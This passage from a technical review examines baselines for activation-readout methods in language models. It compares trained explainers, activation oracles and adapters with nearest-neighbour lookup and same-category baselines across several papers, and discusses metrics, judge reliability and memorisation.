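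The most informative comparison for a word is with the rest of its column, which shows how often the readout mentions that word when the word is wrong. Comparing along the row would miss the problem with "book", because the descriptions for the "book" model could mention "book" often and other words rarely.

The researchers repeated the count after further training to check whether the readout had learned to interpret activation differences or just to mention more concrete nouns. For Qwen2.5-7B, average mentions of the correct word on seven held-out models rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. After training, the readout no longer mentioned "leaf" for every held-out model, but it began to mention "snow" wrongly, in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for a model with a different word. For Gemma-3-12B, correct mentions rose only from 5.9% to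 10.0%, and wrong ones were at or below 1%. The low counts for wrong words are good evidence that the improvement was specific to each model's word, though "snow" needs a higher threshold than the others.

This test keeps the activations and answers paired and changes only the label used for scoring. Shuffling the activations, or swapping facts between datasets as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) does, tests something different.

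### Direct uses are rare, but brain imaging has close relatives

Few studies seem to apply the same-category baseline directly to activation readouts. Neither Li and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues include a random pick from the correct category among their baselines for SAE features.

Research on reconstructing images from brain activity has addressed the same problem more directly. In pairwise identification, a common test in that field, a reconstruction counts as correct if it is more similar to the image the person saw than to another image from the test set. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) calculates what a decoder would score if it recovered only the image's category, assuming k categories of equal size and a large test set.

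The other image comes from the same category with probability 1/k. The decoder then has nothing to distinguish the two images, so it is right half the time. If the other image comes from a different category, the decoder is right every time. The expected score is

(1/k) · ½ + (1 − 1/k) · 1 = 1 − 1/(2k)

When chance is 50%, a decoder that recovers only an image's category scores 75% with two equally common categories, 90% with five and 95% with ten. A decoder could therefore reach 95% without recovering any detail that distinguishes images within a category. Adding categories raises the score of a category-only decoder, even though it makes the test look harder, because the other image is less likely to share the correct image's category.

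*Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* (2015) compared decoders trained to predict the features of individual images with decoders trained to predict the average features of each image's category. The test was to identify the correct category from two options. The decoders trained on individual images tended to be more accurate for objects that people saw, while those trained on category averages tended to be more accurate for objects that people imagined. Information about a particular image can improve accuracy on this test only if it also helps to identify the category.

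In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review attempts to reconstruct what people imagine. They warn that a powerful image generator can produce a realistic picture that depends only weakly on the brain signal. When the signal contains little information, the generator can produce a typical picture for the category instead. Their proposed measure of how much a reconstruction depends on the signal includes a within-category null comparison, but they describe it as a diagnostic that still needs validation. A language model that describes activations carries a similar risk, because a typical description of the category would read just as well as a specific one.

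### How common metrics reward the category

Li and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates each description from 1 to 5. The prompt includes an example of each rating, shown here with the credit it earns:

| Readout's description | Original label | Rating | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking recipes | financial transactions | 1 | 0 |
| dogs and cats | farm animals | 2 | 0.25 |
| sunny weather and rain | climate conditions | 3 | 0.5 |
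| jazz musicians and concerts | music | 4 | 0.75 |
| Shakespeare's plays | works by Shakespeare | 5 | 1 |

The middle three rows give credit for a related answer that differs from the label. The prompt also tells the judge to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5, so some near misses earn full credit.

These examples suggest that g, the credit for a wrong label from the right category, could be around 0.25 for a loose category such as animals and 0.75 for a tight one such as music. With 50 labels per category, the baseline would then score between 0.27 and 0.76. A researcher can't determine g from the rubric, but can measure it by running the judge, with the same prompt, on pairs of original labels from the same category. This would also build the judge's errors into the baseline.

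A simpler approach is to report exact and semantic matching side by side. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* does this for question-answering readouts that try to identify a model's hidden word. Exact matching requires the answer to contain the word, while semantic matching uses a language model to count close clues and associated words as well. The comparison covers three kinds of oracle, tested on models that give hints about their word but avoid saying it:

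| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact match | Semantic match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| From a model with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% | 15 points |
| From a model with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% | 16 points |

Semantic matching ranks the oracles in the same order but narrows the gap between the best and worst from 59 points to 48. About half of the worst oracle's answers were not close in meaning to the word, so its problem goes beyond missing the exact term.

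A graded metric raises the same-category baseline only when it scores labels in the same category as related. The experiment uses five hidden words, including "leaf" and "moon". If the category is "hidden words in this experiment", a uniform random pick is exactly right 20% of the time, and semantic matching would add little, because "moon" is not a close clue to "leaf".

Recall@k is another way to give credit for closeness. It is the share of test items whose correct topic is among the k closest to the generated description. To measure closeness, Pepper and colleagues convert each description to a vector with a text-embedding model and compare it with a vector for each Wikipedia topic. One of their adapters, which multiplies the activation by a full matrix of trained weights, had a recall@1 of 82.9% and a recall@100 of 98.4%. About nine in ten of the topics it didn't rank first were still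 in the top 100.

Suppose the embedding model places the n labels of a category closer to each other than to any other label, and the same-category baseline returns one of them at random. The correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n, so the expected recall@k is k/n for k up to n, and 100% beyond that. With categories of 50 labels, the baseline would have a recall@1 of 2%, a recall@10 of 20% and a recall@100 of 100%. A readout can therefore reach a high recall@100 by identifying only the category.

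Comparing recall at two values of k gives a rough check on whether a readout identifies more than the right category. A simple adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained on SAE features had a recall@1 of 8.7% and a recall@100 of 44.6% on the Wikipedia topics. Random guessing within a group of 224 related topics would give the same recall@100, but a recall@1 of 0.4%. The adapter must therefore have narrowed some topics down to much smaller groups than 224. This holds even if random guessing gets six attempts per topic, as the adapter did.

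Some scores depend on the feature's activity instead of its label's wording. Detection scoring tests whether a label can be used to pick out the passages where the feature is active, and generation scoring tests whether text written to fit the label activates the feature. Pepper and colleagues point out that a broad label may match many of the right passages but do poorly at generation, while a precise label may do the opposite. A label from the right category could therefore score higher on detection than on generation, so the baseline needs a separate score for each.

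### The width of the categories, and who draws them

With the number of items fixed, narrower categories make the baseline stronger. For 500 items, its exact-match score is:

- 0.2% with one category of 500, where it is the same as a uniform guess
- 2% with 10 categories of 50
- 20% with 100 categories of 5
- 100% with 500 categories of 1, where it simply returns the correct answer.

A readout with 10% exact answers scores five times the baseline when categories have 50 labels, but only half the baseline when they have 5. On a graded score, narrowing the categories also tends to raise g, because the remaining labels are more closely related. In a broad category called "nature", for example, "farm animals" and "dairy cattle" are likely to earn more credit for each other than "farm animals" and "coral reefs". A claim to have beaten the same-category baseline therefore means little unless the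 paper gives the size of the categories. Reporting the score at several widths, from broad subjects down to small groups of close relatives, would be better still.

Some datasets, such as the word analogies, come with categories, but SAE features do not. A feature labelled "city names" could belong with geography, proper nouns or travel writing, and each choice gives the baseline different labels to pick from. Features that respond to punctuation or code formatting may not fit any subject category. If a researcher puts them all in an "other" category, the labels there will have little in common, and the baseline will be weak on those items.

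How a researcher forms the categories can also affect the baseline's score. If the researcher clusters the labels with the same embedding model that computes recall@k, labels in a category will be close together by construction, and the baseline's recall will be high. Using one language model to both group the labels and judge the answers could raise g in a similar way. If the researcher clusters the activations instead, the baseline contains information about which activations are similar, and with small clusters it comes close to a nearest-neighbour lookup that is given the correct cluster.

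In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the list of words for the concealment category came from a language model, and the researchers caution that the results depend on exactly which words it includes. The results for the secret words don't have this problem, because each model has one correct word. The safest procedure is to fix the categories before looking at any of the readout's answers, publish the full assignment of labels to categories, and have a second person or model repeat the grouping to see whether the baseline's score changes.

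## What happened when trained readouts were compared with nearest-neighbour lookup?

Trained readouts mostly beat nearest-neighbour lookup on the kind of vector they were trained on, but some lost to it by a wide margin on other kinds. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested several readouts and a lookup on the same items. In a second comparison, the lookup stored passages of text instead of labels and came within seven points of a trained readout.

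### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. They took its SAE features from Llama Scope and the labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and machine-written descriptions of them. They trained several language models as explainers, which write a feature's label. One of these, the self-explainer, started from Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the model learned to describe its own features. The lookup searched the same features that the explainers were trained on.

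The test used three kinds of vector:

- **Held-out SAE features.** There were 1,550 of these.
- **Full activations.** These came from ordinary web text. The explainers had trained only on single features, whereas a full activation mixes many.
- **Activation differences.** The researchers took pairs of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and subtracted one activation from the other. This leaves mostly what changed between the two.

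A judge model could rate each answer for a held-out feature against the feature's original label. The other two kinds have no labels, so the researchers used the simulator score, which is the correlation (times 100) between a vector's true activity and the activity that a second model predicts from the description.

The true activity at each token is the inner product of the test vector with the activation there. In the passage "She flew from Paris to Tokyo", for example, the true activity on the six words might be 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 6. Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, for a score of 99. Given "travel", it might predict 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 4, for a score of 48. The score depends on whether the predictions rise and fall with the true activity, not on their overall size.

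### Scores with all the training data

| Method | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainer (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explainer | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B explainer | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B explainer, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
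| Llama-3.1-70B explainer, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Original labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The self-explainer beat the lookup on every measure, by 10.8 to 17.7 points. Each lead is at least ten times its standard error, so the choice of test items can't plausibly explain it. On the judge's scale, 17.7 points is about 70% of one rating step.

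The lookup was still competitive on held-out features. Its simulator score was 33.7, which is 78% of the original labels' score. A label copied from a similar feature therefore predicts a feature's activity fairly well, even though it describes a different feature.

SelfIE uses no labelled features, yet it beat the lookup on all three simulator measures. The comparison favours SelfIE because it had five attempts per vector and the lookup had one. Even so, the lookup is not always the strongest simple baseline. On full activations, the self-explainer beat the lookup by 10.8 points and SelfIE by 6.4.

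The judge ranked the two baselines in the opposite order, with the lookup 18 points ahead. Style may be part of the reason. The lookup returns a Neuronpedia label, which the judge compares with another Neuronpedia label, while SelfIE writes something closer to a dictionary definition. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The self-explainer, the lookup and SelfIE all scored higher on full activations than on held-out features, although full activations should be harder to describe. The mean activation m, which also distorts an uncentred lookup, might explain this. At a token with activation h, it adds the same term, ⟨h, m⟩, to the true activity of every full activation from a given layer. A single description that predicted this term well would therefore get part of the score on all of them, whatever each one represents. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives every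 activation the same description, so we can't tell how much of the lookup's 38.9 or the self-explainer's 49.7 is specific to the activation.

### Explainers built from other models

On held-out features, the Qwen3-8B explainer beat the lookup by 11.8 points on the judge's measure and by 6.9 on the simulator score. It lost to the lookup on full activations, scoring 21.1 against 38.9, and also on differences, so a test of held-out features alone would have missed both losses.

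Two details of the design help to explain the reversal. First, Qwen3-8B cannot use another model's vectors without translation, so Li and colleagues put a matrix, called a projection, between the target model and the explainer, with a separate matrix for each layer. They initialised these matrices randomly and trained them together with the explainer. Second, this training used only SAE features, so the projection was never trained to translate full activations. The lookup needs no translation because it compares vectors within the target model's own space.

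Llama-3.1-70B provides a more direct test. With a random starting projection, it scored 12.6 on full activations, lower than any other method. The researchers then tried a projection they had trained on web text to convert the target model's activations into those of the 70B model. The score on full activations rose to 33.8, still below the lookup's score. The score on differences rose from 12.2 to 20.6, about two points above the lookup's.

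Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. To support this, they measured the correlation between where SAE features were active in each explainer and where they were active in the target. It was 94% for Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, and 89% for the Instruct version. It was 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. The explainers' scores broadly follow this order.

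The 70B result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, however. The pre-trained projection had also been trained on full activations from web text, the same kind of input as in the test, while the random one had been trained only on features. Some of the improvement could come from that difference in training. Qwen3-8B, with a similarity of almost zero, still beat the lookup on held-out features, so similarity can't be necessary for beating the lookup on the kind of vector an explainer was trained on.

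### Does self-explanation need a hundred times less data?

Li and colleagues claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than lookup because it achieves comparable results with 0.8% of the training data. They trained explainers on 1,024 features per layer, about 32,000 in total, and reported each result as a percentage of the same method's final score. The self-explainer reached 71%, 80%, 89% and 81% of its final scores on the four measures.

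Multiplying these percentages by the final scores gives approximate scores at 0.8%:

| Method and labelled data | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainer, 0.8% | 54 | 36 | 44 | 26 |
| Lookup, 0.8% | 32 | 19 | 21 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B explainer, 0.8% | 25 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Lookup, all data | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
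| SelfIE, no labelled data | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On the three simulator measures, the self-explainer trained on 0.8% of the data beat the lookup that used all of it. The lookup had about 125 times as many labelled features, so "a hundred times" is, if anything, an understatement for these measures.

On the judge's measure, the self-explainer fell about four points short. The lookup's score rose from about 32 to 58.5 as its pool doubled seven times (a 128-fold increase), an average of just under four points per doubling. If each doubling added the same amount, the self-explainer with 0.8% of the data was about as good as a lookup with slightly less than half of it, so the saving in data was closer to sixtyfold than 128-fold. "Comparable results" is a fair description, but the size of the saving depends on the measure.

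The SelfIE row is a bigger problem for the claim. With no labelled data, SelfIE scored 36.4 on held-out features and 43.3 on full activations, about the same as the self-explainer trained on 0.8% of the data. On these two measures, a small amount of training seems mainly to have made the model do reliably what it could already do untrained at the right scale. This reliability is useful in practice, because a researcher who doesn't know the answer can't pick the best of five descriptions by its score. But it means that a data ratio compares two quite different things, since the lookup has to get everything from its labelled features, while the self-explainer starts from a model that can already describe its own vectors to some extent.

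The exception is differences, where the self-explainer scored about five points above SelfIE with 0.8% of the data and eleven points above with all of it.

Training a language model does not guarantee this efficiency. With 0.8% of the data, the Qwen3-8B explainer did worse than a lookup using the same data on all four measures, including the two on which it beat the lookup when trained on more data.

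### The same test on Gemma-2-9B

Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, as the target. They report only the judge's score on held-out features:

| Method | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct explainer | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B explainer | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B explainer | 34.5 |
| Lookup in the same layer | 33.1 |
| Lookup in all layers | 32.4 |
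| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 24.1 |

The self-explainer again beat the lookup, this time by about ten points. The lookup again scored about three quarters as high as the self-explainer, although both scored far lower than on Llama.

The Llama explainer was 1.4 points ahead of the same-layer lookup, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the result is consistent with no difference. On Llama's features, the Qwen3-8B explainer had been ahead of the lookup by nearly twelve points on the same measure. The lead of an explainer built from a different model can therefore vary widely between targets, even on held-out features.

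The Instruct version scored 13.7 points higher than the base version, a larger gap than the base version's lead over the lookup. On Llama, instruction tuning had made almost no difference to the judge's score. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma gained other useful abilities from this tuning, which outweighed any loss of similarity to the target. There are no Gemma results on full activations or differences, so we can't tell whether the other-model explainers' losses would recur on Gemma.

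### How reliable is the judge?

To check the judge, Li and colleagues asked a person to compare 100 pairs of answers and say which one matched its label better, or whether they were equally good. The judge's scores implied the same preference in 64 cases and the opposite preference in three. The researchers also gave partial credit for near agreement, such as when the person called two answers equal and the judge scored them 1.0 and 0.75. This raised agreement to 81.25%, the figure they quote in the main text.

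This check gives reasonable support for an average over 1,550 items, where random errors mostly cancel. But it comes from one person and doesn't separate the lookup's answers from the explainer's, so a judge that systematically scored one method too high could still pass.

The researchers also read 100 of the explainer's answers that the judge had scored 0, and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

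- In about 43.5% of cases the original label was at fault, because it was ambiguous or simply wrong.
- In 11% the judge was wrong to reject the answer.
- In 18% the feature was active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, which leaves very few examples to describe it from.
- In about 27% the explainer made an error with no such excuse.

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its original label was about technical terms for computational processes. The explainer wrote that the feature indicates comparisons or contrasts, which is a much better description than the original label, but it scored 0.

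Li and colleagues conclude that the automated score may underestimate the explainer. That seems right, but the 27% for explainer errors leaves out the rarely active features, which they also count as explainer errors. Including those features brings the total to about 45%.

The effect on the comparison with lookup is less clear, because nobody did the same analysis for the lookup's zeros. A wrong label on a test feature would lower both methods' scores, but the label that the lookup copies may also be wrong. An explainer trained on many thousands of labels is less affected by a mistake in any one of them, so some of the self-explainer's lead could come from smoothing out bad labels. Testing a lookup that combines several neighbours would help to show how much.

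### A lookup over stored text

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained methods find anything that a search through stored activations would miss. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with a short stretch of the surrounding text. HARP has no labels. Instead, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, infers what the activation represents from the retrieved text, so HARP is not a simple lookup like those described so far.

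They tested HARP on the same kind of secret-word model that Karvonen and colleagues used, with 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B. In this test HARP makes a single search:

1. It subtracts the mean activation from the query.
2. It removes the ten directions in which the stored activations vary most, because these mostly reflect generic content.
3. It retrieves the ten most similar activations, skipping those taken from punctuation and very common words.
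4. GPT-4o-mini reads the ten passages and guesses the word.

HARP scored 73%, compared with 80% for a trained Activation Oracle and 51% for a method that gave a language model the labels of active SAE features. HARP did at least as well as the oracle on several words, including "moon" and "book".

The seven-point gap is uncertain. Each method made 200 guesses, ten for each word, so the gap amounts to about 14 guesses. The gap's standard error would be about four points if all the guesses were independent, and it is probably larger because guesses about the same word are unlikely to be independent. The score also counts related words as correct, such as "music" for "song", which could help a method that reads the general theme of ten passages more than one that names a word directly.

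Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that the oracle's advantage on this task is largely due to retrieval. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because HARP searches general text rather than the oracle's training examples, and so doesn't test what is recoverable from them. Li and colleagues' lookup is a cleaner test of that because it uses exactly the explainer's training set. GPT-4o-mini also contributes some inference, since the secret word need not appear in any retrieved passage.

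HARP beat the oracle on the other tests, but these say little about lookup:

| Test | HARP | Activation Oracle | SAE method | How HARP gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% | One search |
| Detecting a named concept, all negatives (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | A probe built from sentences it writes |
| Detecting a named concept, hard negatives only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | The same probe |
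| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% | A probe of the same kind |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. To detect a concept, HARP generates 25 minimal pairs of sentences, runs them through the target model and takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. It does not use the stored activations for this. HARP also scores every token and keeps the highest value, while the oracle receives one average over the whole response. A concept that appears in only a few words could easily get lost in that average. Each concept has only two to eight hard negatives, which are texts on a related topic that avoid the concept.

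In a fourth test, each method had to list five main concepts from the average activation of a passage. HARP covered more of the passage's concepts than either trained method, on both summaries of US Congressional bills and short Wikipedia paragraphs. In this test it can search up to 25 times, removing each concept it finds before searching again. Its performance on the bills depended on the pool of stored activations. The original documents included so little legal text that no stored activation matched a bill's subject. Performance recovered after Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of other legal documents. This is an advantage of retrieval, since the oracle would need more training to cover a new field, but it also means that HARP had added material on the test's subject matter that the oracle did not.

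### Recent papers without a lookup baseline

Several recent papers compare readouts only with other readouts or with untrained patching. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses Patchscopes, SelfIE, LatentQA and Activation Oracles as its baselines. Li and colleagues use nearest-neighbour lookup only for describing vectors. They also train explainers to predict the effects of changing an activation or removing part of the input, and compare these explainers with each other and with an untrained model.

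Pepper and colleagues don't report a lookup either, but they check for memorisation by comparing the loss on training vectors with the loss on held-out ones. Their largest adapter, a full matrix with 16.8 million trainable numbers, had a loss of 0.64 on its training features and 1.74 on held-out features. They describe it as having effectively learned a high-dimensional lookup table. The simple adapter, with 4,097 trainable numbers, had almost no gap between the two losses, but its held-out loss was 1.79, so the larger adapter still did slightly better on new features despite memorising heavily. The larger adapter's gap shows that it memorised, but doesn't show what score copying would get.

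Pepper and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to a lookup with a learned similarity. For a prompt such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the target model has to work out that the author is Plato, whose name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They trained linear probes to convert activations into text-embedding vectors and select from a fixed set of entities. With ten attempts at each position, the probe for the best layer found the missing entity in 67% of cases, compared with 73% for the adapter at its best layer. With all layers and positions combined, the figures were 85.6% and 91%. The adapter's lead is modest, but it had to generate the name rather than just choose it from a set.

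*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct a short text from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 0.61 when Llama also wrote the reconstruction. Three earlier trained readouts scored between 0.42 and 0.49, and SelfIE scored 0.12.

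A lookup would be easy to add to this design. It would find the training text whose activation is most similar to the one being read and pass that text to the same question-answering model. With 165,760 training texts to search, it might well do better than SelfIE, especially on questions about the general topic. For example, a news report about one election could supply a passable answer about the topic of a report on another election, though it would probably give the wrong names and dates.

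## What does beating these baselines show?

A readout that beats a nearest-neighbour lookup does more than copy the closest stored label, at least for that similarity measure and reference pool. A different search might have matched the readout. On activation differences, Li and colleagues' self-explainer beat a lookup across all layers by 13.5 points, but a lookup that searched only the vector's own layer came within 3.4 points of it. On held-out features, the all-layer lookup did better than the same-layer one, so neither pool is best for every kind of vector.

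An average score can also hide how rarely two methods differ. Suppose a readout and a lookup do equally well on 80 of 100 held-out items, the readout does better on 15, and the lookup does better on 5. The readout does better more often, but copying could still explain most of its answers. A paper can show this by reporting all three counts.

Beating the same-category baseline shows that the readout has information finer than the category, but only if the metric isolates that information, which graded scores often don't. Suppose a judge gives 0.75 credit for "music" when the correct label is a kind of music, and 0.5 for a random other label from the music category. A readout that answers "music" for every item in that category then beats the baseline by almost 0.25 without telling any two of them apart. Within-category accuracy avoids this problem because "music" would rarely be the exact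 label.

The Wikipedia topics of Pepper and colleagues are a clearer case, even though their paper has no same-category baseline. With a single attempt per topic, their best adapter ranked the correct topic first 82.9% of the time. A random pick from the correct category would do as well only if the 49,637 topics were split into about 41,000 categories, averaging 1.2 topics each. Categories that small would not be useful, so the adapter must have recovered more than the topic's category.

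Researchers usually want to show that a readout has learned structure, meaning a general relation between activations and descriptions that also holds for activations unlike those in the training set. But a readout could also beat a lookup that returns one training label because the lookup uses a poor similarity measure, the labels are noisy, or the readout words its descriptions better or blends several neighbours. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a stronger baseline.

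### How much an adapter can memorise

Neither the main text nor the appendices of Pepper and colleagues' paper contain a nearest-neighbour lookup. Their adapters are still useful here, because we can work out how much each one is able to memorise. Every adapter takes a vector h of 4,096 numbers and passes its output to the same frozen language model:

| Adapter | Formula | Trainable numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, Wikipedia topics |
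|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scalar affine plus low rank | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Low rank only | UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Full rank | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The losses are measured on held-out vectors, and lower is better. U and V are narrow matrices, here with 64 columns each, so UVᵀ responds to only 64 directions, while W can transform every direction differently.

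Adding the bias b to the scale-only adapter lowers the loss on SAE features by 2.76, out of a total improvement of 3.22 for the best adapter, which gives the 85% figure. The same calculation gives 80% for the Wikipedia topics and 96% for the larger of two dictionaries of Gemma-2-9B features. Since b is the same for every vector, it carries no information about any one of them, but it may help the language model use the information in αh. The paper does not include an adapter with only a bias, f(h) = b, which would measure the constant part directly.

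The scalar affine adapter can't be a lookup, because it has only 4,097 parameters, applies the same α to every direction, and trained on tens of thousands of labelled features. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) also say on the project's website that such an adapter can't memorise special cases for particular vectors. We can therefore rule out copying without running a lookup baseline, although a lookup might still score higher.

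This argument also limits what the adapter can have learned. Most of the relation between vectors and words must already be in the frozen language model, learned during its own training. Training the adapter is still useful, because it finds a scale and a bias at which the model can use that relation.

### When a full-rank adapter becomes a lookup table

The full-rank adapter can memorise, and the reason is visible in how it trains. Under plain gradient descent, each training vector hᵢ changes W by a multiple of cᵢhᵢᵀ, where cᵢ is a correction to the output that makes hᵢ's label more probable. If W₀ is the starting matrix and each cᵢ now stands for the sum of hᵢ's corrections, the trained adapter computes

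Wh = W₀h + Σᵢ cᵢ⟨hᵢ, h⟩

The adapter therefore adds up stored corrections, each weighted by the similarity between its training vector and the new one. If most training vectors are at nearly right angles to h, only the corrections from its closest neighbours matter much, which is close to what a lookup does. (Pepper and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales the updates, so the formula is only approximate for their adapters.)

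SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions, so the corrections the adapter stores for them interfere little with each other. This fits the large gap between the adapter's losses on training and held-out features, and the researchers' comparison with a lookup table. The Wikipedia vectors mostly vary in about 200 dimensions, even though there are 44,673 training topics. A correction for one topic therefore affects many others, so the adapter does best with a rule that suits them all. Only about 200 × 4,096, or 0.8 million, of its 16.8 million parameters have much effect on these vectors. The same design that memorised SAE features had a recall@1 of 93.7% on held-out Wikipedia topics with six attempts.

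The Wikipedia topics also have about 17 labels each, compared with one per SAE feature, so the extra labels could have prevented the memorisation. Pepper and colleagues tested this by changing the number of labels in each dataset. With one label per Wikipedia topic, the held-out loss kept falling throughout training. With six labels per SAE feature, the held-out loss reached its minimum 36% of the way through the first pass over the data and then rose. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the number of dimensions remains the most plausible cause.

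A lookup that returns a single stored label could not name a held-out Wikipedia topic, so copying cannot explain the 93.7% result. A simpler trained method might still do as well.

### A poor similarity measure

A nearest-neighbour lookup may lose to a learned readout only because it uses the wrong similarity measure. *All Bark and No Bite* showed that a few dimensions can dominate raw cosine similarity, and a readout can learn to ignore them. *F-BLEAU* (2019), a study of information leaks in computer security, found that nearest-neighbour rules do well when outcomes change gradually from one point to the next. It found them misleading only for an artificial system whose distances worked against the correct classification.

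The stronger baseline is a lookup with a learned metric. The researcher trains a matrix M so that ⟨Mvᵢ, Mv⟩ is high for vectors with similar labels, then copies the label of the best match in the pool. If this lookup performs as well as the readout, the readout may have learned which directions matter for meaning but still be unable to describe anything that isn't already in the pool.

*Datamodels* (2022) defines a test image's nearest neighbours as the training examples that most affect a model's output on it. For each test image, it learns weights that predict the output from which examples were in the training set. The examples with the largest weights are the neighbours, and they tend to look like the test image. The same method would identify the labelled features that each of a readout's answers depends on most, but it would take a lot of compute because the readout must be retrained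 on many different subsets of its data.

### Noisy labels

A readout may also beat a single-neighbour lookup by averaging out label errors, which the lookup copies. If the labels are yes-or-no answers, each neighbour's label is right for the test item 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five neighbours is right 84% of the time. A lookup with several neighbours is therefore a stronger baseline. If it matches the readout, averaging may be all that the readout added.

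Averaging also helps explain how a readout can outscore the labels it was trained on. In ordinary regression with N measurements, p coefficients and random errors of variance σ², the errors add about σ²p/N to the average squared error of the fitted values. With 1,000 measurements and 10 coefficients, that is 1% of the variance of the original errors. Pepper and colleagues use this comparison to argue that an adapter can be more accurate than individual labels if it captures a real relation between vectors and meanings.

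The paper's best example is the feature with the useless label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". The adapter described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written to fit that description activated the feature. In other extreme cases, every wording of the original label failed on all ten texts, while an adapter's description succeeded on all ten. This happened for 30 of 4,541 features (0.7%) from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and for 87 of 3,243 (2.7%) from Llama Scope. These cases show that such improvements are possible, but they are too rare to explain the average. We would also need to know how many opposite cases there were, in which the original label succeeded and the adapter's description failed.

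Averaging removes only random errors. If the labelling model had described every programming feature with the same vague sentence, the adapter would have learned to write that sentence too.

### Better wording

A readout can also win because it phrases the same idea in a way that suits the metric. For SAE features, Pepper and colleagues test this with paraphrases. One baseline's six candidates are all copies of the original label, and another's are the original label plus five paraphrases by a language model. The hit rate is the percentage of texts written to fit the best candidate that activate the feature:

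| Features | Repeated label | Label plus paraphrases | Scalar affine adapter | Share of the adapter's lead that paraphrasing closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 41.1 | 46.1 | 47% |
| Goodfire, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 63% |
| Goodfire, Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 62% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 38.9 | All of it |

Choosing among different wordings accounts for about half or more of the adapter's lead over its training labels. Without that advantage, the adapter still leads by 3 to 6 points on the Llama models, which is more than chance would plausibly produce, but it has no lead on Gemma. In their lay summary, Pepper and colleagues claim only that the descriptions are sometimes more accurate than the labels, which fits these results better than the unqualified claim in the abstract.

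The result also depends on the metric. In a test of recognising passages where a Llama Scope feature is active, the best adapter and the original labels both scored 0.722. On the 70B model, the scalar affine adapter scored 0.760 on this test, compared with 0.701 for the paraphrases.

Another experiment helps separate wording from content. Pepper and colleagues trained a scalar affine adapter on labels in capital letters, then varied the strength of the input vector. With a weak vector, all the descriptions were in capitals, but the hit rate was only 12.6%. With a strong vector, only 1.4% were in capitals, and the hit rate was 24.6%. The hit rate peaked at 42.8% at an intermediate strength. The adapter's bias seems to supply the format and generic content, while the vector supplies the specific meaning. With the usual choice among six candidates, this adapter did almost as well as one trained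 on normal labels (60.7% versus 61.8%).

A learned readout may beat a nearest-neighbour lookup only because its wording is better. To test for this, a language model can summarise the labels of the k nearest neighbours, which makes the baseline as fluent as the readout. The language model can also infer things that the labels don't mention. Given "French museums", "Impressionist painters" and "railway stations", it might well guess the Musée d'Orsay. A readout that only matches this baseline might be doing something similar internally.

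### Interpolation among neighbours

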